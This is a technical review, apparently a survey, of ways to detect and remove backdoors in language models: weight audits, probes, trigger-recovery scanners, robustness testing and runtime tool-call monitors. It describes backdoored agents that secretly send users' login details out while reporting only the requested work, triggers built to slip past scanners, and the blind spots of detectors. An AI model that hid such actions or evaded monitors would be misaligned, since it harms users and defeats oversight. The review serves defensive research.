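Searching for a few large changes suits direct edits like those in the Microsoft study. A backdoor added by fine-tuning, like AISLE's, may spread small changes over many weights, much as legitimate fine-tuning does. The comparison would still show that the model had changed, but the pattern would not look suspicious.

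Many public models also differ from their originals for reasons their users know about. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count more than 9,000 Hugging Face models with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Somebody could add a backdoor at the same time, and users would expect the weights to differ anyway. Compression causes a similar problem because it changes nearly every weight, but a defender can compress the trusted original with the same tool and settings and compare the two compressed files.

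Comparing weights also misses tampering elsewhere in the file. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models that users had downloaded 2,428 times. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a harmful program after the weights and later altered the chat template, the text that software wraps around each prompt. Neither step required changing the weights. A defender should therefore compare the whole file, including its template and computation graph.

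### Classifiers trained on many models

A defender who has no reference for a particular model can try to learn what altered models have in common. The defender builds or collects many clean and altered models and measures properties of each, such as how widely its weights vary. A classifier trained to separate the two groups by these measurements then gives any new model a suspicion score.

TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme that Reese and colleagues describe, is the main public test of this approach. Its weight statistics worked much less well on large models than on small ones. Part of the difficulty is that each training example for such a classifier is an entire model. Building 1,000 models with 8 billion weights each would be very expensive, and a classifier given all the weights would still have eight million times as many inputs as training examples, so it could easily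 find differences that are due to chance. Summaries of the weights reduce this risk but may leave out the few weights that matter. The trigger-like weaknesses that Reese and colleagues found in clean models can also cause false alarms.

Adapters are easier to study because researchers can train hundreds of them with little compute. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector that calculates five statistics for each change an adapter makes to a model's attention layers, the parts that combine information from different words. The researchers reason that a backdoor creates a simple link from trigger to response, and that this link dominates the adapter's weights. They calibrated the detector on 400 clean adapters for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion weights. For all three models, it separated clean test adapters from poisoned ones without running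 the model.

How well such a detector performs on a public site depends on how closely the site's adapters resemble those used for calibration. Suppose a defender sets the alarm threshold just above the highest score among 400 clean adapters. Even if new clean adapters come from the same source, up to about 0.75% of them could exceed the threshold, which is 75 false alarms per 10,000 adapters. Adapters from thousands of unrelated publishers vary more, so they could cause many more false alarms.

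A second check can reduce the false alarms. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presents a two-stage approach for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. Suppose each stage of such a screen catches 95% of altered adapters and flags 10% of clean ones, and the screen raises an alarm only when both stages flag an adapter. If their errors are independent, the screen flags only 1% of clean adapters and still catches about 90% of altered ones. For 10,000 adapters, ten of them altered, false alarms fall from about 1,000 with one stage to about 100 with two. The second stage will help much less if both rely on similar measurements, because they will tend to flag the same clean adapters. CrowdStrike sells security products, so buyers have reason to want its detector tested on adapters the company did not select.

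These classifiers are least reliable on altered models that differ in kind from their training examples. If every backdoor in the training set left one dominant link in the weights, a classifier may miss a backdoor that works through many weaker links. It might also flag a harmless adapter that teaches a single simple habit, such as always answering in a fixed format, because that adapter could have one dominant link too.

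Classifying weights cannot detect architectural backdoors like those of Langford and colleagues, which left the weights identical to those of a clean network.

### Reading activations with a linear probe

A linear probe takes the activations at one point in a running model and calculates a single number that measures how strongly they point in a chosen direction.

To find the direction, a defender can give the model pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as the same question followed by "yes" or "no". If *aᵢ*⁺ and *aᵢ*⁻ are the activations for the two texts in pair *i*, and there are *n* pairs, the direction is the average difference:

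*v* = (1/*n*) Σ (*aᵢ*⁺ − *aᵢ*⁻)

The score of a new input with activations *a* is *v* · *a*, and the probe raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the only pair has activations (4, 1) for "yes" and (1, 2) for "no". The direction *v* is the difference between them, (3, −1). A new input with activations (3, 1) scores 3 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 8, and one with activations (1, 2) scores 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1. With a threshold of 5, only the first raises an alarm. Real models have thousands of activations at each point, but the calculation is the same and takes almost no time.

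In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers tried this on the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. They built the probes' directions from general questions paired with opposite answers, such as "yes" and "no" to whether the model was doing something dangerous, without using the triggers or examples of the hidden behaviour. The probes distinguished prompts on which the models would misbehave from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.99.

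This is the best result of the three approaches, but it addresses a narrower problem. The researchers already knew that the models had backdoors and could supply prompts with the trigger. A probe on a deployed model can flag a prompt that contains the trigger, perhaps in time to block the answer. It does not find the trigger beforehand, and if it has flagged nothing, that may only mean that nobody has used the trigger yet. The models also came from one research group, which had put the backdoors in deliberately, and other backdoors may not produce activations that point in the same direction.

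In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tested whether such a direction could switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. They built a direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post and pushed the models' activations along it while the models ran, a technique called steering. This worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a defender would not normally know the trigger.

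An activation pattern can accompany a behaviour without causing it, so the experiment does not contradict the 2024 result. A probe might still detect the backdoors in these models, even though steering failed to remove them. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so a defender who tries steering needs to read those answers as well.

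Zeng and colleagues instead used probes to check whether a model's activations contain enough information to recognise a trigger. For triggers that appeared during a task, such as in a tool's output, the probes were highly accurate on new tasks after only a few examples. For triggers in the user's request, accuracy rose more slowly. When they retrained the probes for mid-task triggers on text that stopped just before the trigger, the probes still did better than chance because the preceding text gave clues.

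These probes read activations from just before the layer that the attack edits, so what they detect would also be present in an unaltered model. A clean model represents the words and topics in its input, including any that an attacker might use as a trigger. A defender who trains a probe to recognise a suspected trigger may therefore get excellent accuracy on a model that has no backdoor. The probe's score is evidence of tampering only if it predicts a change in the model's behaviour.

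Editing the last feed-forward layer also limits where a probe can detect the attack, because all earlier activations stay unchanged for the same text. When the trigger is present, a probe in the middle of the model gives the altered and clean models the same score. Differences appear there only after the altered model has begun to write its command, because its output then becomes part of its input. To catch the change sooner, a defender would also have to monitor the last layer's output.

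Even a well-placed probe may measure the wrong concept. A direction built from questions about danger might activate when a model is about to write insecure code, but there is little reason to expect the same when an edited model names Gagarin as the first man on the moon. That answer need not involve the idea of danger, and the model may process the false fact just as it processes a true one.

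## Recovering a hidden trigger from a finished model

Comparing weights or reading activations can make a defender suspicious of a model. Recovering the trigger gives stronger evidence, because anyone who has the model can add the trigger to a prompt and watch the behaviour change.

### The smallest change that forces an answer

A picture of a stop sign normally has to change a lot before a classifier labels it a speed limit sign. With a backdoor, one small mark, the trigger, is enough to give almost any picture that label. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to find backdoors. The defender needs the model and some correctly labelled clean pictures, but doesn't have to know the trigger or which label it produces.

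For each label in turn, a program searches for a pattern Δ and a mask *m*, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. A pixel with value *x* becomes

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)*x* + *m*Δ

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel as it was, and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern. The program adjusts the pattern and the mask to minimise

loss(*y*, *f*(*x*′)) + λ|*m*|

Here *f*(*x*′) is the model's answer for the changed picture, *y* is the label under test and |*m*| is the sum of the mask values. The loss falls as more pictures receive the label *y*, and the second term penalises large changes. The program tunes λ so that more than 99% of the clean pictures receive that label.

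The result is one size, |*m*|, for each label. The defender then looks for a label with an unusually small one. If a label's size is *s* and the median of all the sizes is *M*, its outlier score is

|*s* − *M*| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from *M*. Multiplying it by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. Wang and colleagues flag a label if its size is below the median and its score is above 2. Here is an invented example with seven road signs:

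| Label | Size of smallest change | Distance from median | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 12 | 58 | 4.9 |
| Stop | 62 | 8 | 0.7 |
| Give way | 66 | 4 | 0.3 |
| No entry | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Roundabout | 74 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Keep right | 78 | 8 | 0.7 |
| Road works | 82 | 12 | 1.0 |

The median size is 70 and the median distance from it is 8, so "speed limit" scores 58 / (1.4826 × 8), or 4.9. A score based on the mean and standard deviation would be just over 2, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation.

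Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored classifiers of handwritten digits, road signs and faces. All six had a label that scored above 3, while none of the clean versions had one above 2. The method was less precise at identifying which labels the attacker had chosen. In a face classifier with 1,283 labels, it flagged the right one and 23 others. If the sizes followed a bell curve, about 29 clean labels would fall that far below the median by chance. But chance may not fully explain the extra flags, because the clean version of this classifier had no flagged labels.

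The recovered patterns worked on more than 97.5% of pictures, but they didn't always resemble the attacker's trigger. In two face classifiers, the original mark covered about 3,500 pixels, while the values in the recovered masks summed to 311 and 574, and the masks lay in a different part of the picture. The search finds the smallest change that activates a backdoor, and that change is enough to repair the model. Wang and colleagues briefly retrained each classifier on correctly labeled pictures carrying the recovered pattern. Attack success rates fell from at least 97% to at most 6.7%, and accuracy dropped by no more than 3.6 points.

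The method works best when the trigger is small and affects every kind of image, and when only a few labels have backdoors. In the 43-label road-sign classifier, detection became unreliable when the trigger covered more than about a fifth of the image or more than eight labels had backdoors. If a trigger affects only one kind of sign, the defender has to test every pair of original and target labels, which takes 43 × 42 = 1,806 searches instead of 43.

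### Why text is harder to search

A program can search for an image trigger by making a pixel slightly lighter, checking whether the target label has become more likely, and continuing in the direction that helps. Text triggers are harder to find because the program has to swap whole tokens, and a swap that matches part of the trigger may have no visible effect until the rest is in place.

A chatbot also has no list of labels for the defender to check one by one. Its hidden behaviour could be a slogan, a security flaw or a biased recommendation, so the defender must either guess the behaviour or find a sign of tampering that doesn't depend on what the behaviour is.

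Clean models have trigger-like weaknesses too, so a search may find one of these instead of a planted trigger. For example, some odd phrases, known as jailbreaks, make a clean chatbot comply with requests it would normally refuse.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid most of the search by looking for the trigger in text the model has memorised. Language models can reproduce passages from their training data, and these Microsoft researchers found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. Their scanner needs the model's files but no training data, reference model or knowledge of the trigger. It has four steps:

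1. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, so that the outputs vary.
2. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters. From the largest group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Biologists search DNA for recurring patterns in a similar way.
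3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how the model reacts.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

The score in step 3 combines three signatures of a trigger. One is that, in the attention layers, the tokens of an ordinary prompt draw little information from a trigger placed before them, as if the model were processing the trigger separately.

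Another signature is low entropy, which means the model's output has become more predictable. Entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where each *p* is the probability of one possible next token. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits of entropy, while one token at 97% and three at 1% give 0.24 bits.

The third signature is divergence from the model's usual answer, which becomes improbable when the trigger is present. The scanner adds up the three measurements:

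*L* = γ*L*(attention) + δ*L*(entropy) + ζ*L*(divergence)

The divergence term is the average log-probability of the usual answer, scaled for the size of the vocabulary, so it falls as that answer becomes less likely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. The scanner averages *L* over the prompts, and the lowest averages are the most suspicious. In its blog post on the scanner, Microsoft lists three different signatures: combined changes in attention and entropy, leaking of poisoned data, and partial triggers that often work too.

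Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 altered models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, 45 of which they poisoned themselves. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) in which the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and five of the six in which it produced insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%.

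Detection did not clearly depend on model size. The scanner missed five models with a fixed sentence. One had 270 million weights, two had 1.5 billion and two had 8 billion. In these cases, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it outside the top ten.

One of the five successes on insecure code is doubtful. In that case, the scanner found a code fragment that more than doubled the share of insecure answers, rather than the trigger itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues count the fragment as a variant of the trigger, but such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write less secure code, so the result is not clear evidence of the backdoor.

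The scanner does not always need the exact trigger. In the smallest models, any one of the trigger's five tokens activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the five, while Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that different words, and the original trigger in different positions, could also activate backdoors. But the Llama model that Souly and colleagues backdoored mostly did not respond to a phrase that only resembled its trigger.

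The team's poisoning method probably made the trigger easier to recover, because half of the training examples contained it. *PoisonForge* used about 1% poison, and the 250-document study used far less. A model trained on over a thousand examples containing a string is more likely to repeat it than one trained on ten. The 88% detection rate may therefore not hold for attacks that use less poison.

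The scanner also has to be tuned to the hidden behaviour more than its design suggests. To detect the fixed sentence, step 4 measured whether answers to different questions had become similar. To detect insecure code, it used a program that looks for security flaws, and the step 3 score used different weights. A defender who doesn't know which behaviour to look for would need a range of such checks, and each would add false alarms. A chatbot that recommends needless MRI scans would probably pass both existing checks.

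Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two other detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on some of the same models. The scanner detected all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, while the reported detection rates were 92.3% for BAIT and 33.3% for ICLScan. The BAIT figure may include a clean model, because 92.3% matches 12 out of 13 but is impossible with 12 models, so the exact gap between BAIT and the scanner is uncertain. The gap looks small on Phi-4-mini and on Llama-3.1-8B, where BAIT's rate was 76.9% and the scanner's was 83.3%, but larger on a model with 1.5 billion weights, where BAIT's rate was 42.8% and the scanner's was 66.7%.

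Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The scanner cannot check a model available only through a hosted service, and Microsoft has not tested it on models that handle pictures or sound. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

### When the defender knows which behaviour to fear

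*ToxScreen*, a benchmark from July 2026, tests what a defender can find with the model's weights but no training data or reference model. The defender knows which behaviour to look for, such as compliance with harmful requests, but doesn't know whether anyone has altered the model. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models for the test, with 1 to 70 billion parameters each.

In the most successful method, a simple look-up, the researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the feared behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

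These figures measure how well the method recognises a trigger, but they are weak evidence that a defender could find one. The researchers put the true trigger into the pool and inserted every candidate at the position the attack had used in training. A real defender would know neither the trigger nor its position. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random pool of 24,000 would contain a given token about 19% of the time.

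A defender could instead test the whole vocabulary, which would take about 19 million prompts for each position. That requires a lot of compute but is possible for a single-token trigger. For a two-token trigger, even the smaller pool gives 576 million ordered pairs (24,000²), and testing each on 150 prompts would take about 86 billion prompts.

Gradient-based search can look for a trigger without starting from a list that contains it. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which token swaps would make the feared behaviour more likely, tries the most promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. The researchers tried three such methods, and none recovered a planted trigger. Instead, the methods found jailbreaks, which produced the feared behaviour without using the backdoor.

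Jailbreaks also make some of the look-up's successes less impressive. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label to "safe", so the trigger's first-place ranking means little. In a Llama-3.1-8B model with a backdoor against refusals, the median random token worked on 53% of prompts. Jailbreaks can also outrank the trigger, which ranked 345th in one version of Qwen3-4B. A model that is this easy to jailbreak is suspicious, as is one with an unusual score on a truthfulness test, but neither sign reveals the trigger.

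### Telling a planted trigger from a jailbreak

To separate the two, *ToxScreen* measures how a candidate affects the part of the model that produces refusals. The measurement starts with *B*, which shows how strongly the model's activations point in a direction associated with refusing. *B* depends on the weights θ and the input *x*. Its mixed second derivative,

*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂θ∂*x*

describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of the weights on refusal. This is a kind of curvature, since it measures how a slope changes. In a real model, *M* is a huge table of numbers, which the researchers summarise by its largest singular value, σ₁, the most that *M* can stretch any input change of length 1. They then compare σ₁ with and without a candidate *c*:

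ρ(*c*) = σ₁(with *c*) / σ₁(without *c*)

A low ratio suggests that the candidate makes the model bypass its refusal mechanism. In a toy model, let refusal strength be *B* = *g* × *w* × *h*, where *h* is how harmful a request looks, *w* is a learned weight and *g* is how far the mechanism is switched on. The mixed second derivative with respect to *w* and *h* is then simply *g*. With *w* = 2, a jailbreak and a trigger can weaken refusal equally but give very different ratios:

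| Input | *h* | *g* | Refusal strength | Second derivative | Ratio ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Same request with a jailbreak | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Same request with the trigger | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The jailbreak makes the request look harmless to a mechanism that still works, while the trigger mostly switches the mechanism off.

In the benchmark's results, a candidate counts as a likely planted trigger if it causes the behaviour on at least 30% of prompts and its ratio is at most 0.80. *ToxScreen* reports that this rule removes most of the jailbreaks and keeps nearly all the planted triggers. The evidence for this is limited, because the supporting chart averages the planted triggers over different attacks, leaving one point per model size. The paper's description of the method also gives a stricter ratio cut-off of 0.70. In addition,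 the rule only sorts candidates that the defender already has.

The difference between triggers and jailbreaks may also be less clear in other models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that triggers made harmful requests resemble harmless ones inside the model, which is how the jailbreak works in the toy example. A trigger that works this way might not lower the ratio much.

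A defender who cannot find the trigger may still be able to remove the backdoor. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) add known backdoors to a suspect model. They found that the model comes to represent the unknown backdoor and the added ones similarly, so fine-tuning it to respond normally to the known triggers also weakens the unknown backdoor. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41%, and accuracy on clean inputs stayed within 0.5% of the original. But the defender does not learn what the unknown trigger was, so cannot easily test whether the backdoor is gone.

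### Triggers that are not strings

A trigger can be a topic, a style of writing or a property of the whole conversation. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), researchers have also built backdoors that activate when someone fine-tunes the model, or when several short strings appear in different parts of a conversation. A search for one suspicious phrase cannot fully recover these triggers.

When the trigger is a topic, the search may find related words. One set of models in *ToxScreen* learned to stop refusing harmful requests when a prompt contained one of several phrases referring to Joe Biden. In Llama-3.1-8B, phrases referring to Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, on up to 97% of prompts, although the training had not used them as triggers. These phrases had low curvature ratios, between 0.14 and 0.22. A defender could conclude that the backdoor responds to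 prominent American politicians, but could not tell that the attacker had chosen Biden.

Another attack in the benchmark made models write negatively about one famous person in response to prompts about that person. The strongest version at each model size succeeded on 55% to 100% of relevant prompts. The attack has no trigger string, and the researchers think a token search would miss it, as would a defender who doesn't already suspect which person it targets.

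*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. Language models encode each token's position, so a model can learn to behave differently once the text reaches a certain length. The words can be ordinary, and a normal conversation can activate the backdoor by going on long enough. No string search can recover such a trigger, though a tester who repeats the same questions in conversations of different lengths might notice the change.

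Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for the general topic of a trigger. The defender starts with a public model that is presumably clean and trains it to match the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trained model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because the ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger. The defender then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and ranks the topics by how much the two models' activations differ.

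In one test, the trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and just mentioning the books did not activate the backdoor. The researchers ranked 518 topics, using ten prompts for each. Prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average topic, and prompts expressing obsession with a different fictional series scored 2.7 above. A person reading the top of the list could combine these two clues and test whether obsession with Harry Potter was the trigger. Relevant topics also ranked well above chance in the other seven backdoored models, but the defender still has to work out the exact trigger from the list.

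The researchers wrote a few of the topics themselves to be close to the triggers. This made the test easier, though less so than including the triggers themselves, which they did not do. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar topics. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights. Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect the method to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because it has no related topics.

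The method could complement Microsoft's scanner, which looks for strings in memorised text. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner's memory step on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak signs that the model had memorised the poison. They also trained one backdoored model, the Harry Potter model, to hide from their method. Its backdoor then worked on at most 48% of the prompts that should have activated it, down from 100%, but Harry Potter also fell from first place in the method's ranking to between 9th and 86th.

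A defender who already knows the hidden response may be able to work backwards to the topic that triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues calculated which changes to a model's activations would make a known response more likely on ordinary prompts. They translated these changes into concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into separate features, many of which people can interpret.

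Researchers recovered the triggers of three backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In the hardest case, one researcher built the model and another had to find the trigger knowing only the response it produced, a fixed sentence telling the user not to rely on pseudoscience. Their method produced a list of features that included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also unrelated ones such as medical conditions. By testing prompts with different combinations of these features, the second researcher worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

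These backdoors were easier to recover than most because each had a fixed response that hinted at its trigger. In a more realistic test, a model had learned from invented documents to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas. The researchers knew about the warning and could make the model give it on other prompts, but none of the main features they found were related to peanuts.

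## Testing and monitoring behaviour that benchmarks do not reach

A defender who cannot find a trigger by inspecting a model's internals can still try to elicit the hidden behaviour with test inputs, or monitor the model in use for that behaviour.

### Varying what a benchmark holds fixed

A benchmark usually presents each question once, in one wording and under one set of conditions. *Robustness testing* repeats the questions with different wording or conditions. If the model's behaviour changes when nothing relevant to the question has changed, the tester has reason to investigate.

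| Condition | What the tester changes | What this could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The year stated in the prompt | Insecure code that appears only from a certain year |
| Wording | Formal, casual or slang versions of a request | A backdoor triggered by a style of writing |
| Named entity | The person, company or software project in the request | Hostile answers about one person |
| Language | The language of the request | Behaviour that an attacker taught in only one language |
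| Sampling temperature | How often the model picks unlikely words | A hidden action that the model otherwise almost never takes |

Random prompts will almost never contain an attacker's rare trigger phrase, but a tester can check triggers such as years or famous names by working through a list. Suppose the tester tries ten years, five styles, 20 names, four languages and three temperatures. Varying one condition at a time gives 42 settings, which takes 840 prompts at 20 questions each, but would miss a backdoor that needs two conditions at once, such as a certain name after a certain year. Trying every combination would take 240,000 prompts. A compromise is to choose combinations so that every pair of settings from different categories occurs together at least once. There are 200 pairs of a year and a name, so this takes at least 200 combinations, or 4,000 prompts.

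Clean models also respond differently when the person or language in a prompt changes. They write more critically about a notorious criminal than about a popular singer, and they make more mistakes in languages that were rare in their training data. A tester therefore needs to compare the model's output with its output about a similar person, or with a clean model's output. Testing a long list of people and languages also produces more false alarms.

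Unlike the other conditions, temperature can change a model's behaviour without changing the prompt. A model gives each possible token a score *z* and picks it with a probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token. If a model at *T* = 1 has a 99.9% chance of continuing normally and a 0.1% chance of starting a hidden action, then at *T* = 2 the odds of continuing normally fall from 999 to 1 to about 32 to 1, and the hidden action starts about 3% of the time.

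### STRIP, an early test for answers that stay too stable

A strong backdoor trigger makes an image classifier output the attacker's label even when much of the picture changes. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this stability to detect triggers while the classifier is running. The method blends many copies of each incoming picture with different clean pictures and has the model classify the blends. In one example, the model's answers varied when a clean handwritten 8 was blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. When the 8 carried the trigger, the model classified every blend as a 7, the attacker's label.

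The program scores each picture by entropy, which is low when the model is sure of its answer. If *Hₙ* is the entropy of the model's prediction for blend *n*, and there are *N* blends, the score is

*H* = (1/*N*) Σ *Hₙ*

A score below a threshold raises an alarm. The defender sets the threshold using only clean pictures, for example so that 1% of them score below it. The defender needs neither the trigger nor the model's weights.

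With 100 blends per picture and a false-positive rate of 1%, the test missed no triggered pictures in four of five combinations of trigger and dataset. In the fifth, a small square on handwritten digits, it missed 1.85%, which contradicts the paper's claim that the share was always below 1%. Digits may have been harder because the formula measures the uncertainty of the model's prediction for each blend, not whether predictions differ between blends. A clean model that classified four blends as four different digits with high confidence would therefore score close to zero. Clean digits did score lower on average than clean photographs, about 0.2 against 1.

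The check takes little compute. For road signs, ten blends were enough, and running them took about a third longer than classifying the picture once. The check also worked with large triggers, which Neural Cleanse has trouble finding.

The test works only if the trigger overrides everything else in the picture. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it is not suited to triggers that work only on certain kinds of image. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports that the test also failed on a model with an altered architecture. Twenty pictures scored almost the same with and without the trigger, and the test flagged none of them.

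*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extended the approach beyond images. For text, Gao and colleagues had suggested replacing random words and checking whether the prediction stays the same. A chatbot has no fixed list of labels, so a tester would have to measure whether whole answers stay too similar, as Microsoft's scanner does in its last step.

### An agent with a hidden tool call

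Agents can do harm through their actions while their written answers look normal. In the SilentCall study of September 2026, Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to complete software tasks by issuing commands, or tool calls. When the prompt gave a chosen year or later, the agents also made a hidden call to send the user's login details to a nonexistent outside address. They did this on at least 99.6% of 1,000 triggered requests, and on at most 0.6% of the same requests with an earlier year.

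The agents' replies described only the work the user had asked for, and in the main test none mentioned the extra call. A user who read only an altered agent's summary would see no sign of the theft. When the researchers showed the unaltered model the same call and its result, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies.

To see whether benchmarks would show the change, the researchers ran 18 of them, covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety. They also fine-tuned a clean version of each model on the same conversations without the poisoned half. The table gives average scores, with a range for the three poisoned versions of each model:

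| Model | Original | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52.1 | 44.9 | 45.5 to 46.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5 | 56.0 | 55.4 to 56.1 |

The smaller model lost about six points after fine-tuning on poisoned data and seven after fine-tuning on clean data, so the loss came from fine-tuning in general. A buyer who compared the poisoned model only with the original could have mistaken the loss for a sign of tampering, or dismissed it as a normal effect of fine-tuning.

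Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the attack leaves no trace on standard benchmarks. The average scores support this, but some individual scores differed a lot. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions, one poisoned version of the smaller model scored 61.7% and the clean version 68.0%, a gap of about 11 standard errors. On a coding test, the same poisoned version scored 30.0% and the clean one 11.1%. Luck with the questions cannot explain gaps this large, but ordinary variation between training runs might. The study has only one clean model of each size, so it cannot show whether the poison caused the gaps.

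### How much poison the agent needed

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B 161 times, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as learnt if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests, which happened in 63 runs.

No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, and success became common from about 1,000. Even 750 poisoned examples were not enough when they made up 49% of the data. This supports Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Success also generally rose with the poisoned share, from none of 18 runs in the lowest group to all four in the highest, with one dip in between, so Pallakonda and colleagues go too far when they say there was no steady trend. Runs with more poisoned examples usually had a higher poisoned share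 too, so the grouped figures cannot separate the two effects.

The clean examples affected whether the behaviour stayed hidden. In 31 of the 36 successful runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, the model made the malicious call on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. The same was true in seven of the 27 successful runs with fewer clean examples. A tester would find most of the models that exceeded 2% without knowing the trigger, because they misbehaved in normal use.

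Monitoring the training itself would not have helped. Four runs on the same data ended with almost identical training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

### Four ways to look for the hidden call

Pallakonda and colleagues tested four detectors on the fully trained models:

| Detector | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check each tool call before it runs | The calls and the conversation | Caught every malicious call, with a 1.73% false-positive rate |
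| Sample at high temperature | The weights and a way to recognise the bad call | Flagged all six altered models and neither clean one |
| Compare weights | The original model and a clean one trained the same way | Altered models had changed about 1.5 to 2.2 times as much |
| Run truthfulness and safety benchmarks | The benchmarks and the same clean model | No reliable difference |

The first detector is a runtime monitor with two stages. A small classifier labels each call safe, warning or critical in about four milliseconds. For critical calls, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call. On a pool of 6,826 legitimate and 3,181 malicious calls, the classifier alone caught all the malicious calls but also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. Adding a language model with 2 billion weights cut the false-positive rate to 1.73%, or about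 118 calls, and the monitor still caught every malicious call. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 legitimate calls a day would cause three or four false alarms a day.

The monitor took half a second per call on average, partly because nearly a third of the calls in the pool were malicious and all of those went to the slower judge. If every call were legitimate, the classifier would send only 16.35% of them to the judge, and the average would be about a fifth of a second. Using a smaller judge made detection slightly worse than using the classifier alone, because it missed two malicious calls that the classifier had caught.

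The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 3,181 malicious calls contained the same command. The classifier gave them all the same score to four decimal places, so any threshold would catch practically all of them or none. It is encouraging that the command did not appear in the classifier's training data. But the test shows only that the monitor recognised one command in many conversations, not how many other commands it would catch.

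Testers can look for the hidden call without the trigger by sampling at high temperature. At a temperature of 2, the altered models made the call on 2.1% to 4.1% of ordinary requests, while the clean models never made it in 12,000 attempts at temperatures of 1.5 and 2. If the true rate is 3%, a tester who tries 100 prompts has about a 95% chance of seeing the call at least once.

The researchers could recognise the call because they knew its exact text. A real defender would need something like the runtime monitor to recognise it, and the monitor's false alarms could hide the real calls. In 3,000 attempts, a 1.73% false-positive rate would produce about 52 alarms from a clean model. An altered model that made the hidden call 2.1% of the time would produce about 114, including false alarms. To tell the two models apart, the defender would need to know fairly precisely how many alarms a clean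 model produces at that temperature.

The weight audit uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference between two models in the share of weights that lie below any given value. Compared with the original Qwen3-4B, the largest statistic in any part of the model was 0.0067 after poisoned fine-tuning and 0.0030 after clean fine-tuning, a ratio of 2.2. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.0410 and 0.0280, a ratio of 1.46. However, poisoned training ran for about twice as many steps. At equal numbers of steps, the ratio fell to 1.95 for Qwen3-4B and to 1.25 for Qwen3-8B, which is below the researchers' suggested cut-off of 1.3.

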